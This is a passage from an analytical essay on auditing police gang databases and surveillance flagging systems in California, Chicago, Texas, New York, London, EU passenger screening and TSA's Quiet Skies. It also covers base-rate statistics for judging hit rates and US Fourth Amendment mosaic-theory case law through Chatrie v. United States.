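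The auditors could find no evidence that nine of the 29 unsupported arrests had taken place. The other 20 were for common offences such as breaking probation or possessing drugs. When the auditors questioned an arrest for illegally having ammunition, Sonoma's administrator replied that possession of ammunition "by a gang member is a gang crime". The administrator was assuming the gang membership that the arrest was meant to prove, much as the immigration board did with Cristian Diaz Ortiz's friends. In one Los Angeles case, the auditors could find no trace of the "reliable informant" cited in the file, and the department replied that the reliable source was the officer who made the decision.

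The gangs were poorly documented too. The auditors examined nine, and the agencies could show that one had met the definition of a gang when they entered it, but could not show this for the other eight.

The tests on the whole database found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police listed them. Police had listed 28 of them partly for admitting to being gang members. CalGang should have deleted anyone who went five years without a new criterion, but 628 people had deletion dates beyond that limit, 257 of them by more than a century. The software had let officers enter future dates for criteria, including one in the year 9992, and then counted five years from those dates. Such errors affected well under 1% of records, but they were easy to find, so evidently nobody had been checking for them.

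CalGang's agencies audited about 330 of their own records a year, which the state auditors criticized as less than 1% of the total. A random sample of 330 would give a fair estimate of the error rate, so the number matters less than who did the checking. The Sonoma sergeant who entered about 95% of his agency's records was also responsible for auditing his region, and administrators reported their audit results only orally.

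Police officials told the auditors that a listing did people little harm, because CalGang only points to documents held elsewhere. The rules forbade using CalGang for job checks or as the basis of expert opinion, but three agencies said they had used it to screen job applicants or military recruits, and the auditors found at least four appeal cases that cited it in support of an expert's opinion. They also found 65 active accounts belonging to people who had left their agencies.

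Since 2014, state law has generally required police to notify children and their parents before listing a child. Los Angeles and Santa Ana could show that they had done this properly for 35 of the 129 children whose records the auditors checked, and their letters did not give the specific reasons for the listing. Families rarely objected. In Santa Ana, an investigator reviewed each objection and a corporal telephoned the family. Santa Ana received 19 objections and removed seven children from the list, while Los Angeles received five and removed none.

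### What changed in California

Three of the four agencies accepted the audit and Sonoma rejected it. The state legislature then put California's Department of Justice in charge of CalGang and froze its use from January 2018 until agencies had reviewed their records. The attorney general lifted the freeze in March. The certification behind that decision rested on a sample and checks of particular criteria, not a full review, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 12 Responses*.

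Two months later, 17 of 30 records that the department supplied from a new audit turned out to be unsupported. The department later said it had chosen the 30 to illustrate passes and failures. In the full audit of 460 records, reviewers removed 55, or 12%, for missing evidence. Over five rounds of audits, they examined more than 6,000 records and deleted about 15%. Some of the deleted records may have been sound but come from agencies that no longer supplied documents. But both rates are close to the 13% of people that the state auditors had found in 2016, so neither the first audit nor the freeze seems to have cleaned up the older records.

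In June 2020 the Department of Justice stopped every agency in the state from using entries made by the Los Angeles Police Department, after the force's internal audit revealed how much of its information was inaccurate. The full review that the auditors wanted by September 2019 was still unfinished in August 2022. San Diego's police had completed theirs by 2019, while other agencies said they lacked the staff.

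### Chicago and Texas

Chicago's police had no single gang database to sample. In 2019, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds a Lack of Controls and Procedural Fairness Protections* described a patchwork of data systems and applications accumulated over the years, with incomplete and contradictory entries that nobody regularly corrected or deleted. Over 20 years, officers had marked 134,242 people as gang members on forms called Gang Arrest Cards, and 91.3% of those people were Black or Latino men and boys. More than half of the cards came from 13 of the city's 77 community areas. The counts alone do not show whether this reflects a concentration of gangs, of officers filling in cards, or both.

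The department shared this information with more than 500 outside agencies, including immigration authorities, without any agreement on how they could use it. It did not tell people they were listed or give them a way to appeal. The label could have serious effects, because the city's ordinance protecting immigrants excluded anyone police associated with a gang. Errors are also hard to undo once shared, because correcting Chicago's copy does not correct the copies other agencies hold.

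The police agreed with the findings and promised a new unified system, but gave no date. They also said they would keep all the existing data. A single system would be easier to search and audit, but moving the old entries into it would copy their errors too. The department's plans fell well short of the appeals process and protections for children that the inspector general had recommended.

Federal rules require agencies to check at least every five years that each record in TxGANG, Texas's statewide gang database, still meets the entry criteria. The Texas State Auditor's Office's *A Follow-up Audit on the Department of Public Safety's Texas Gang Intelligence* (2025) found that 7,199 of 65,832 records, or 10.9%, had missed that check as of November 2024. Of those, 1,579 had last been checked more than ten years earlier.

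About nine in ten of the late records belonged to people sentenced to prison. The state pauses the deletion date during a sentence, and its Department of Public Safety had treated the review as paused too. The auditors replied that federal rules still require a review every five years. They added that the system counts the whole sentence, so a person paroled early may stay listed long after release without a review. The remaining 654 late records contained invalid data, including one with an expiry date in 3003.

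By this second visit, the department had fully carried out three of the six recommendations from 2022 and substantially carried out a fourth. It had not finished the other two, which were the five-year check and the written policy requiring it. The department agreed to contact agencies with overdue records and delete any records the agencies did not promptly check. Even full compliance with the five-year check would show only that someone had looked at each record on time.

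### New York

New York's audit tested both evidence and dates. The city police department's (NYPD) Criminal Group Database listed 16,141 people in December 2022, 99% of them Black or Hispanic. Police had added 1,689 of them as minors. Police can add someone who admits gang membership, to an officer or in their own social media posts, or whom two independent sources name as a member. Otherwise they need two weaker signs, such as frequenting a gang location and associating with known members.

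For the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (2023), the inspector general for the police first sampled entries from 2013 onwards and found that many had too little explanation to assess. The NYPD said its paperwork had improved in 2018, so the inspector general drew a new random sample of entries from 2018 to 2022. The main results, covering 494 entries, therefore describe the years when the NYPD said its paperwork was better.

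Some forms in that sample asked a colleague to add the person to a named gang and gave no reason. Police cited two independent sources as at least part of the reason for listing 136 people, but ten of those forms named no source and 27 named only one, so 27% did not show the required two sources. On other forms, police counted emojis alone as an admission of gang membership. A police representative told investigators that writing "Happy Birthday" on a gang member's Facebook page could be enough to make someone a known associate.

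Location was one of the grounds for listing 6,402 people, about 40% of the database. Some forms named an entire public housing development as the gang location, and two children in the sample lived in the development named on their forms. Every resident shares that signal, so its likelihood ratio among residents is 1.

The department's rules required it to review adults' entries every three years and children's every two. Of the 211 completed reviews in the sample, 18 were on time. Another 179 reviews were overdue and had not been done. One detective did the reviews, typically 400 to 450 entries a day, which left roughly a minute for each.

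More than 90% of renewals were based on some further contact with police, which makes people who live where police are most active more likely to stay listed. In a separate sample of 19 children whom police had listed at 13 or 14, the department renewed one child's listing because officers wanted to question the child as a witness. Sixteen of the 19 files mentioned sealed arrests, which state law generally bars police from using without a court order.

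The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (2025) reports on a second sample, of 531 people. The explanations had improved, and every listing based on an admission on social media now had screenshots attached. But some officers had named themselves as one of the two independent sources. The NYPD had promised to tell parents within 60 days of listing a child, but it had not told any.

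Review delays had worsened, and at least 151 people had waited between six months and more than five years past the due date. This was partly because a vendor's coding error scheduled reviews after three years instead of two for some people listed at age 16 or 17. The department has since corrected the error and says no review is now more than eight days late.

The database shrank from 13,989 people in June 2024 to 8,563 in October 2025. The department was clearing its overdue reviews then, so many of the roughly 5,400 who left had probably stayed on the list only because nobody had looked at their files. The NYPD (2026) has accepted all 13 of the inspector general's new recommendations. One is that a supervisor approve every renewal. The department had already accepted that recommendation in 2023 but had not carried it out.

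These reforms improve the paperwork without changing what counts as an admission. Amsterdam News' *Why Black and Brown people wind up on NYPD gang database* (2025), published after the second audit, reports continued criticism of listings based on photographs and emojis. Gotham Gazette's *Why We Should Abolish the NYPD's Gang Database, Not Reform It*, a 2023 opinion article, objects more broadly that the inspector general recommended better procedures without asking whether the city should have the database at all.

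### Whether being listed did harm

The first New York report opens its findings by saying that investigators found no evidence that the database had harmed anyone. S.T.O.P., a campaign group that wants the database banned, condemned that statement and pointed to racism in police enforcement.

The finding is weak because the office never ran a test that could have detected harm. The report says such a test would mean following listed people over time, looking at their jobs, housing and schooling, and working out whether the listing or something else in their past had caused any difference. The office considered this beyond the scope of its work. It looked at three listed people who believed the database had hurt them, but did not determine whether any of them was right. One had spent more than 18 months in jail awaiting trial before prosecutors dropped many of the more serious charges. Prosecutors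 told the office that a listing plays no part in charging decisions or plea negotiations.

Most people could not have complained, since the department did not tell them they were listed and, until late 2022, routinely refused to answer those who asked. Officers can also find gang labels in precinct files outside the database. A label can lead to harsh treatment whichever source it came from, but the separate files make it harder to show that the database was responsible.

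Harm of this kind is plausible because any uniformed officer in New York who searches a person's name can see the gang listed for that person in the database. Researchers could compare listed New Yorkers with similar unlisted ones, as RAND did for Chicago's Strategic Subject List. The vendor's coding error also offers a natural comparison, because it kept some teenagers on the list a year longer for a reason unrelated to their conduct.

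### London

London's Metropolitan Police set up its Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing gang crime or becoming its victims. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, began investigating the Matrix in October 2017 after Amnesty International raised concerns. Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws* describes the result, a legally binding 27-page notice ordering the police to comply with the law.

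IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws* identifies the force's failure to distinguish perpetrators from victims as a central failing. Someone who had once been attacked could therefore look like a gang member to anyone who read the list. The force also shared the data too widely with outside bodies. The Independent reported that the breaches went back to 2011 and affected children, and that, according to Amnesty, young Black men and boys made up more than three-quarters of the list.

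The regulator gave the force six months to reform and did not order it to stop collecting the information. According to Verdict, the required changes included separating victims from suspects and erasing people who did not meet the criteria. The force later removed 374 people, according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. The Metropolitan Police had to comply with the whole notice, but American auditors can usually only recommend such changes, and the NYPD rejected five of the inspector general's original 17 recommendations. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in *Metropolitan Police Gangs Matrix* that it investigated because misused data can damage trust in the police.

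### The case for keeping the records

Police in all these places say the records solve and prevent serious crime. An officer in Salinas, California, used CalGang to identify a murder suspect from his name, physical description and suspected gang. Witnesses picked the man out of a set of photographs, and a court convicted him. The officer urged colleagues to record as much as they could, because even a minor contact might help solve a murder. California agencies have also used the database to identify murder victims from their tattoos.

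The NYPD argues that a central database preserves knowledge that would otherwise be lost when detectives retire or move to another precinct. It also says the records help prevent revenge attacks. If someone shoots a member of one gang, officers who know the victim's gang and its rivals can send patrols where retaliation is likely. The Metropolitan Police said that the Gangs Matrix had "saved lives".

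The Salinas case is a good example of what such a record can do. The search started from a known crime, and the witnesses were a separate source of evidence, so a wrong entry would probably only have wasted some police time. The case does not justify using the listing itself as evidence, or keeping entries that nobody has checked for years. New York's own prosecutors told the inspector general that the database was of limited use to them. Some doubted that it was up to date and said they would verify any gang label before relying on it.

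None of the audits counted how many cases the databases had helped to solve. Success stories show that an entry can be useful, but not how often entries are useful or how many of the useful ones were well supported. An agency could find out by recording each search and whether it led to evidence from another source.

### Entries that pass an audit

California's auditors found adequate support for 23 of the 25 people they checked from the Los Angeles Police Department. It was the only one of the four agencies where supervisors generally reviewed entries before they were added. Four years later, during a scandal over fake gang identifications, the state cut off all of that department's entries. The audit result was correct by the audit's own standard. The auditors accepted an officer's written statement that a tattoo, a place or a style of dress was gang-related, and marked an entry as unsupported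 only if the document contained no such statement. An entry based on an invented admission would therefore pass if the officer wrote it down carefully.

An entry can also be accurate but prove very little. The teenager did write "Happy Birthday", and the boy does live in the building. An auditor who checks entries against the department's criteria learns whether officers followed the rule, but officers who correctly follow a bad rule will still list the wrong people. To test the rule, someone would have to measure each sign's likelihood ratio.

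An auditor also cannot recover what officers never wrote down. Gang databases include only the people police decided to list, so a sample drawn from one contains nobody whom police considered and left off.

Software that writes summaries will make poorly supported entries harder to spot. New York's auditors could see that the older files were weak because the forms had empty boxes or described a tattoo as "unknown". In the second audit the boxes were full, but the auditors could still spot the weakness because statements from the two sources generally used the same stock wording, to the effect that the precinct knew the person as a member. A language model given one photograph and a nickname could write a fluent, differently worded paragraph for each person, and each file would look like the record of a complete investigation.

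An auditor of such files should therefore open every original document and count the separate observations before reading the summary, then check whether the documents support everything in it. This works only if the agency keeps the originals. The Sonoma sergeant who approved new gangs for 30 counties copied other agencies' paperwork into CalGang and then destroyed it. When the state auditors asked about four of those gangs, he could produce no evidence for any of them.

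## Checking whether the flagged people were rightly flagged

A flagged person can be innocent even if every document behind the flag is genuine. An agency therefore needs to know its hit rate, the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged. Measuring it requires following up the flags and counting, but the records agencies usually keep give the wrong figure, and it is nearly always too high.

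### Why the count comes out too high

Officers write up searches that find something, because prosecutors will need the reports, but they may not record searches that find nothing. Suppose an agent stops 200 drivers flagged by software and finds drugs in ten cars, a hit rate of 5%. If he files reports on those ten and on two of the cars without drugs, anyone who later counts the reports will get a hit rate of 83%. A former Border Patrol agent recalled a similar figure, 85%, for his pattern programme in California. He may have had good grounds for it, but people remember their successful searches better than their unsuccessful ones.

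The result also depends on what the agency treats as a success. Police arrested Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, the truck driver in Kingsville, but prosecutors never charged him, so his flag was right only if the test is an arrest rather than a conviction. An officer who finds a little cannabis on a supposed courier might also call that a success, though he might have found it just as often by stopping cars at random.

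A second flag for the same habit, or a stop that the first flag caused, can look like confirmation of the first flag, but neither adds evidence.

Finally, agencies examine few people whom their systems did not flag, so they have nothing to compare the hit rate with. A hit rate of 5% would be excellent if 1 driver in 10,000 carried drugs, but no better than stopping drivers at random if 1 in 20 did.

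### A sound test

The agency should first write down what will count as a correct flag, for example finding a commercial quantity of drugs in the car. It should then draw one random sample from the people the system flagged and another from those it did not, and have officers examine both groups in the same way. The officers should not know who was flagged, because someone who expects to find drugs will search harder. They should record every examination, including those where they find nothing.

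The imaginary system watches a million people, 100 of them couriers, and flags 99 couriers and 9,999 innocent people. If officers searched 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged people at random, they would find about ten couriers in the first group and almost certainly none in the second. This would show that the flags do better than chance, but officers would still know little about how many couriers the system misses. When a random sample of n people contains no offenders, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 1,000 searches that find nothing are consistent with nearly 3,000 couriers among the 990,000 unflagged people.

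Searching drivers at random would harm innocent people, and police generally have no legal ground to do it. At the border, however, officers may inspect anyone. In a programme called COMPEX, CBP has fully inspected some travellers chosen at random to estimate how many offenders its ordinary checks missed.

Elsewhere an agency can run its software silently, storing the flags where no investigator can see them. After police have caught couriers by other means, the agency checks how many of them the software had flagged. Suppose it had flagged 30 out of 60, compared with 1% of a random sample of drivers. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 50, and if 1 driver in 10,000 were a courier, about 1 flag in 200 would be right. The weakness is that the couriers police catch by other means may not resemble the ones they never catch.

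### Air passengers in Europe

Europe has published more than most places about how it flags travellers. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send each country's Passenger Information Unit their booking records, which include names, routes, payment details and baggage. Software compares the records with databases of wanted people and with criteria that describe how offenders tend to travel. In its review of the system, the European Commission (2020) gave as examples a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay, and a booking through an agency that traffickers use. Staff must review each match by hand before they pass it to the police or another authority.

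The Commission published the share of passengers who got through each stage. Converted into people, the figures are:

| Year | Flagged by software, per million passengers | Passed on after human review, per million | Share of flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,500 | 400 | 84% |
| 2019 | 5,900 | 1,100 | 81% |

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case brought by the Belgian human rights group of that name, the Court of Justice of the European Union summarized this as at least five wrong matches out of six. That share is slightly too high for 2019, but human reviewers did reject most of the software's matches.

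The remaining 16% to 19% are the passengers whom the reviewers thought worth passing on, and the percentages do not show how many of them turned out to have done anything wrong. If 50 in every million passengers were offenders and the reviewers passed all 50 on to the police in 2019, about 1 in 22 of the people passed on would have been rightly flagged. Some of the rejected matches may also have been correct. One country told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because the booking data, which often lack a date of birth, were not enough to confirm who the passenger was.

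The figures also combine two tasks, checking name matches and checking pattern matches. A date of birth usually settles whether a passenger who shares a wanted man's name is that man, but a reviewer has no such fact to check when a passenger's route resembles a smuggler's. The rejection rate for patterns alone could therefore be very different. The Commission described successes, including a previously unknown passenger who matched criteria drawn from earlier arrests and was carrying four kilograms of heroin, but it did not say how many other passengers had matched the same criteria. It admitted that the national statistics were not fully standardised and that investigators often could not isolate what the passenger data had contributed.

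*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) notes that EU countries do not have to report their false-positive rates. It repeats an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year across the EU. The Commission's figures for 2019 look worse. Reviewers rejected matches for 0.48% of passengers, nearly five times the 0.1% in the estimate.

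### What the EU court required

The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that so many wrong matches limited the system's usefulness, but upheld the directive because the system had identified some dangerous passengers. It said the system's suitability essentially depends on the human review working properly. Staff must therefore review every match against clear, objective criteria and document the review. They may refer a passenger to the authorities only if there is reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The software's criteria must count circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt, which a record containing only hits cannot do.

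The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give each one, without human intervention or review. The judges feared that nobody could explain why such a system had flagged someone, so neither a reviewer nor the passenger could challenge the flag. The rule also has a statistical reason, because if the software rewrites its criteria every month, last year's hit rate no longer describes the system in use. Wernick and colleagues point to legal scholarship suggesting that a learning system might still comply if people can understand it and intervene. The EU's AI Act allows police to use self-learning systems under certain conditions, but the court's limits may well prevail for passenger data.

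The court allowed countries to keep everyone's data for six months. After that they may keep only the data of passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk, such as a match that a reviewer has verified, and for no more than five years. The Commission had defended keeping everyone's data for five years, arguing in part that software needs a long history of ordinary travel to learn what is normal and avoid false flags. That is a fair point, but a unit could keep counts of how common each travel pattern is without keeping the names. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board complained of a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025).

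Critics say the court missed the main problem. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2023) objected that the court never said how many false flags would make a system disproportionate. Wernick and colleagues argue that the court relied on human reviewers without accounting for the low base rate. Review can overcome a low base rate, but only if the reviewer brings new evidence, such as a date of birth that separates two people with the same name, because a reviewer who looks again at the same odd route mostly repeats the software's guess.

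### How many false flags the public accepts

Wernick and colleagues also measured what the public would tolerate. In April 2023 a research company surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,550 adults in Finland. Roughly half were asked about flights and the rest about ferries. Each respondent read a scenario in which a computer had flagged some of 200 passengers. Police then checked the flagged passengers and found between zero and four offenders and between one and 30 innocent people. Respondents chose whether to prioritize catching criminals, even if it meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if it meant fewer alerts.

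The researchers estimated from these choices an acceptable false positive rate of 12.9% for flights and 11.1% for ferries. The paper's introduction gives 14.7% and 9.7%, but according to its detailed results those are the rates for women asked about flights and men asked about ferries. With either pair of figures, Finns accepted a rate more than 20 times as high as the one European reviewers faced in 2019.

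This is weak support for such a system. The number of real offenders in the story had no detectable effect on the answers, so people accepted about as many false alarms when police had caught nobody as when they had caught four. The researchers suggest that Finns trust their police unusually well and that respondents may have assumed false alarms happen to other people. The question also covered only one trip. At 12.9% a flight, an innocent person who took ten flights would have a 75% chance of being flagged at least once, if the flags were independent.

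### Quiet Skies

In 2012 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, began Quiet Skies, a programme to give extra screening to travellers who were unknown to the agency but might pose a higher risk. From 2018, air marshals also observed these passengers in the airport and on board, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. AviationPros' *TSA Program Kept Surveilling Some Travelers Without Reason, Audit Finds* reports that the marshals noted whether a passenger was fidgeting, sweating, trembling or staring. According to The Points Guy, their checklist also covered going to the bathroom and touching one's face, which most people do on a long flight.

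*Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined TSA's screening rules. TSA officials told GAO that they had tried to measure whether the rules worked by counting Quiet Skies passengers whom the government later added to its terrorist watchlist. The count left out 93% of the rules. It was also potentially circular, because the surveillance itself could help put someone on the watchlist. GAO suggested that TSA use the results it already had from extra screening at checkpoints. In 2017, GAO had found that TSA lacked valid evidence for most of the signs of stress or deception that it used in a separate programme.

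The department's inspector general, DHS OIG, reported in 2020 that TSA had set no performance goals or measures for Quiet Skies and had not always followed its own guidance. The Points Guy, citing that audit, says the programme led to one passenger being denied travel in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. According to AviationPros, TSA replied that flagged passengers were about 30 times as likely to be high risk as passengers picked at random. Comparing flagged passengers with random ones is the right kind of test, but if 1 passenger in a million were dangerous, a 30-fold increase would make it only about 1 flagged passenger in 33,000. The comparison also means little unless TSA defined "high risk" independently of the rules that produced the flags.

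The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* quotes the department's explanation that the program cost $200 million a year, had not stopped a single terrorist attack and was used to target political opponents. Bennie Thompson called the charge of political use a lie in the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025). Attacks on American flights are so rare that even a perfect system might have gone 13 years without one to stop, so the absence of a foiled attack proves less than the department suggested. This is why TSA needed a measure that did not depend on attacks.

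### Car stops and bank reports

The former agent's 85% for car stops is only a recollection, but banks have produced something closer to a count. American law requires them to report suspicious transactions to the government, and software raises most of the alerts their staff review. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in one year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of the reports. This figure, too, measures investigators' interest rather than customers' guilt. Investigators can read a report in the government's database and use it without contacting the bank, so 4% may understate how useful the reports are. It may also overstate how often they are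 right, because an investigator who asks for more records may find that the customer did nothing wrong.

### Jonas and Harper's objection

Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made an early and influential case against this kind of searching in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They argued that companies can predict credit card fraud because they have a very large number of past frauds to learn from. Terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another, so they offer no reliable pattern to search for. Searching anyway would mostly turn up innocent people, invading their privacy and wasting investigators' time. Jonas and Harper thought agencies should start from known suspects and follow their links to other people. They pointed out that the government knew of two of the September 11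 hijackers before the attacks, and that ordinary investigation of those two could have led to others.

The argument is strongest for terrorism. Customs officers have made enough drug seizures to learn something about how couriers travel, and the European heroin case shows that criteria based on these patterns can find someone previously unknown to the authorities. Software can also combine far more data now than in 2006, but neither this nor the customs experience removes the low base rate.

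People usually reply, as the evaluators of Chicago's list did, that a low hit rate is acceptable if the follow-up is mild. Doctors accept low hit rates in cancer screening, where most women called back after a mammogram turn out to be healthy. By this reasoning, the 4,800 passengers per million whom European reviewers cleared in 2019 lost little, since an official only looked at their bookings. A 1% hit rate may justify a brief look at a booking, but it is far too low to justify a roadside search.

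The reply becomes weaker when the follow-ups continue for years. At the European rate of 0.48% a flight, an innocent consultant who takes 50 flights a year has a 91% chance of being flagged at least once within ten years, if each flight is an independent check. If he is flagged because he shares a name with a wanted man, he may be flagged on every flight. His record can also grow, because if a reviewer wrongly confirms a match, a country is allowed to keep his data for up to five years.

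Each empty search also weakens the case for another. Suppose that 5% of flagged drivers are couriers, and that a search catches a courier half the time. After one empty search, a driver's chance of being a courier falls to about 2.6%. After five it is about 1 in 600, and a sixth search is hard to defend on the evidence that justified the first. A doctor's file would include the earlier clear results, but a system that doesn't record empty searches will still show the officer a 5% risk at every stop.

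## Deciding whether the gathering and combining was a search

An American judge may have no constitutional ground to object to a monitoring system even if nearly all of its flags are wrong. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so the judge must first decide whether police carried out a search. If they did not, the gathering is "invisible to the Fourth Amendment", as the law firm Stevens & Lee puts it in its commentary *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*. Police then need neither a warrant nor any suspicion, however long they watch someone. If they did carry out a search, they generally need a warrant, which a magistrate may issue only on probable cause and for a specific target. In either case, a stop or arrest that follows the monitoring must meet its own legal standard.

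European courts do not first decide whether the gathering and combining was a search. The European Court of Human Rights treats merely storing data about someone's private life as an interference with the right to privacy, so judges go straight to whether the interference was justified.

Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), American courts have found a search when police intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. For decades, two rules meant that collecting most of the records used in long-term monitoring was not a search. Under the first, the third-party doctrine, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they hand to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to a customer's bank records in 1976 and to the phone numbers a person dials in 1979. The second rule came from *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police had used a hidden radio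 beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that drivers cannot reasonably expect privacy in their trips on public roads.

So a payment, a phone call and a drive were each unprotected. Under the mosaic theory, gathering many such pieces of information can be a search even if gathering each one is not.

### How the theory reached the courts

The government used the idea first, to keep its own secrets. Agencies refused requests for even harmless-looking documents on the ground that a foreign spy could combine them with others. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985) the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that had worked on a secret research programme, because someone might use them to identify the researchers.

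In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington turned this reasoning against the government. In *United States v. Maynard*, police had fixed a GPS tracker to a car used by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner suspected of dealing cocaine, and recorded its movements for four weeks. The judges reasoned that a stranger might see any one of his trips but nobody would see them all, and that together they revealed far more than any single trip. One visit to a gynaecologist means little, but one followed a few weeks later by a trip to a baby shop suggests a pregnancy.

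Judge Sentelle disagreed. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, a legal website, he wrote that the expectation of privacy in each trip is zero, and that any number of zeros still add up to zero. Information does add up, though, even if legal rights may not. Suppose that 10,000 cars pass a camera each day, that 1 in 20 of them also passes the next camera on a certain driver's way home, and that the same fraction of the remaining cars passes each camera after that. One sighting leaves 10,000 possible cars. The second, third and fourth cut the number to 500, 25 and about one.

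The Supreme Court heard the same case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) and ruled for Jones on the narrow ground that officers had trespassed on the car to attach the tracker. But five justices wrote or joined opinions that accepted something like the mosaic theory. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, thought that brief tracking on public roads was acceptable and that four weeks was surely too long, but did not say when tracking becomes a search. Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits more or less at will. *What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012), posted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy on the day of the ruling, called the theory a seemingly revolutionary approach.

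A majority adopted much of this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. The Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, because people can hardly live without a phone, and a phone reveals its location whether or not its owner wants it to. The Court did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be a search, and said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras.

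The clearest ruling on combining data is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), decided by the full federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland. Baltimore's police had hired a company to fly planes that photographed about 90% of the city for around 12 hours a day in good weather. Each person appeared as a dot too small to recognise, and the planes did not fly at night, so officers could not simply follow a dot from one day to the next. The court still held, by eight votes to seven, that looking through the images was a search, because it counted what police could infer by combining sources as well as what the planes recorded. Most people start and end the day at home, so officers could work out who a dot was, and they could fill the gaps from street cameras and plate readers.

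### How long, which data and how grouped

Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, set out the main objections soon after Jones. Until then, judges had asked whether each step of an investigation was a search. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argued that judging the whole sequence instead would raise many new questions. Judges would have to decide how many days of monitoring make a mosaic, whether the count restarts after a pause, and whether GPS data, camera images and an officer's own observations should be counted together. They would also have to decide whether the search happens when police collect the data or when they analyse it, and, if the fourth week turns lawful watching into a search, what to do with the evidence from the first. Kerr thought the worry behind the theory was legitimate, but urged courts to keep the older method because they would struggle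 to answer these questions while technology kept changing.

The hardest question for these systems is which records to group together. Suppose the Border Patrol holds two weeks of a driver's plate readings, a county sheriff holds the next two weeks, and a bank has reported some of the driver's cash withdrawals. No single agency has gathered much. Whether anyone has assembled a mosaic depends on whether the judge counts the three records together, and an officer who runs the third query can't know in advance whether the judge will.

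One answer is that courts often draw rough lines. Police who arrest someone without a warrant, for example, generally have 48 hours to bring the case before a magistrate, though a limit of 47 or 49 hours would be about as reasonable.

A more ambitious answer is that science could show when gathering and combining data becomes a search. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes a paper its author wrote with Renée Hutchins, Tony Jebara and Sebastian Zimmeck on whether computer science supports the mosaic theory and at what point a mosaic forms. They cited research in which software got much better at guessing who a person's partner was after five days of phone data, but took about five weeks to get much better at guessing ethnicity. This supports the claim that the amount of data matters. It also means that every fact police might infer has its own threshold, so judges cannot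 use the research to set a single number of days.

*The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) drew on a database of every available decision that cited *Carpenter* and found that lower courts had split over whether to accept the mosaic theory.

### Two hours of location data

*Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026, concerned far less data. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to report the phones that were near a place at a given time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. The officers picked nine of these and got two hours of their movements, including outside that area. They then picked three of the nine and got the owners' names, including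 Okello Chatrie's.

Justice Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, held that this was a search. Google's Location History service logged a phone's location about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in Carpenter. It placed the phone within about 20 metres and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Officers could look back at anyone's movements without having chosen in advance whom to follow. Users also treated the records as a personal journal, much like their email or calendar.

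The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. The Supreme Court replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the protection has never been limited to intrusions that go "too far". An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the search in Katz involved just 18 minutes of recorded calls. A two-hour limit also gives people very little protection when police can choose any two hours from a complete record.

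The majority then used line-drawing problems like those Kerr had raised to support broader protection. If six hours did not count as a search, it asked, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30? Could state and federal investigators take six hours each? Although filed on the government's side, *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) had also urged the Court not to rely on the short period.

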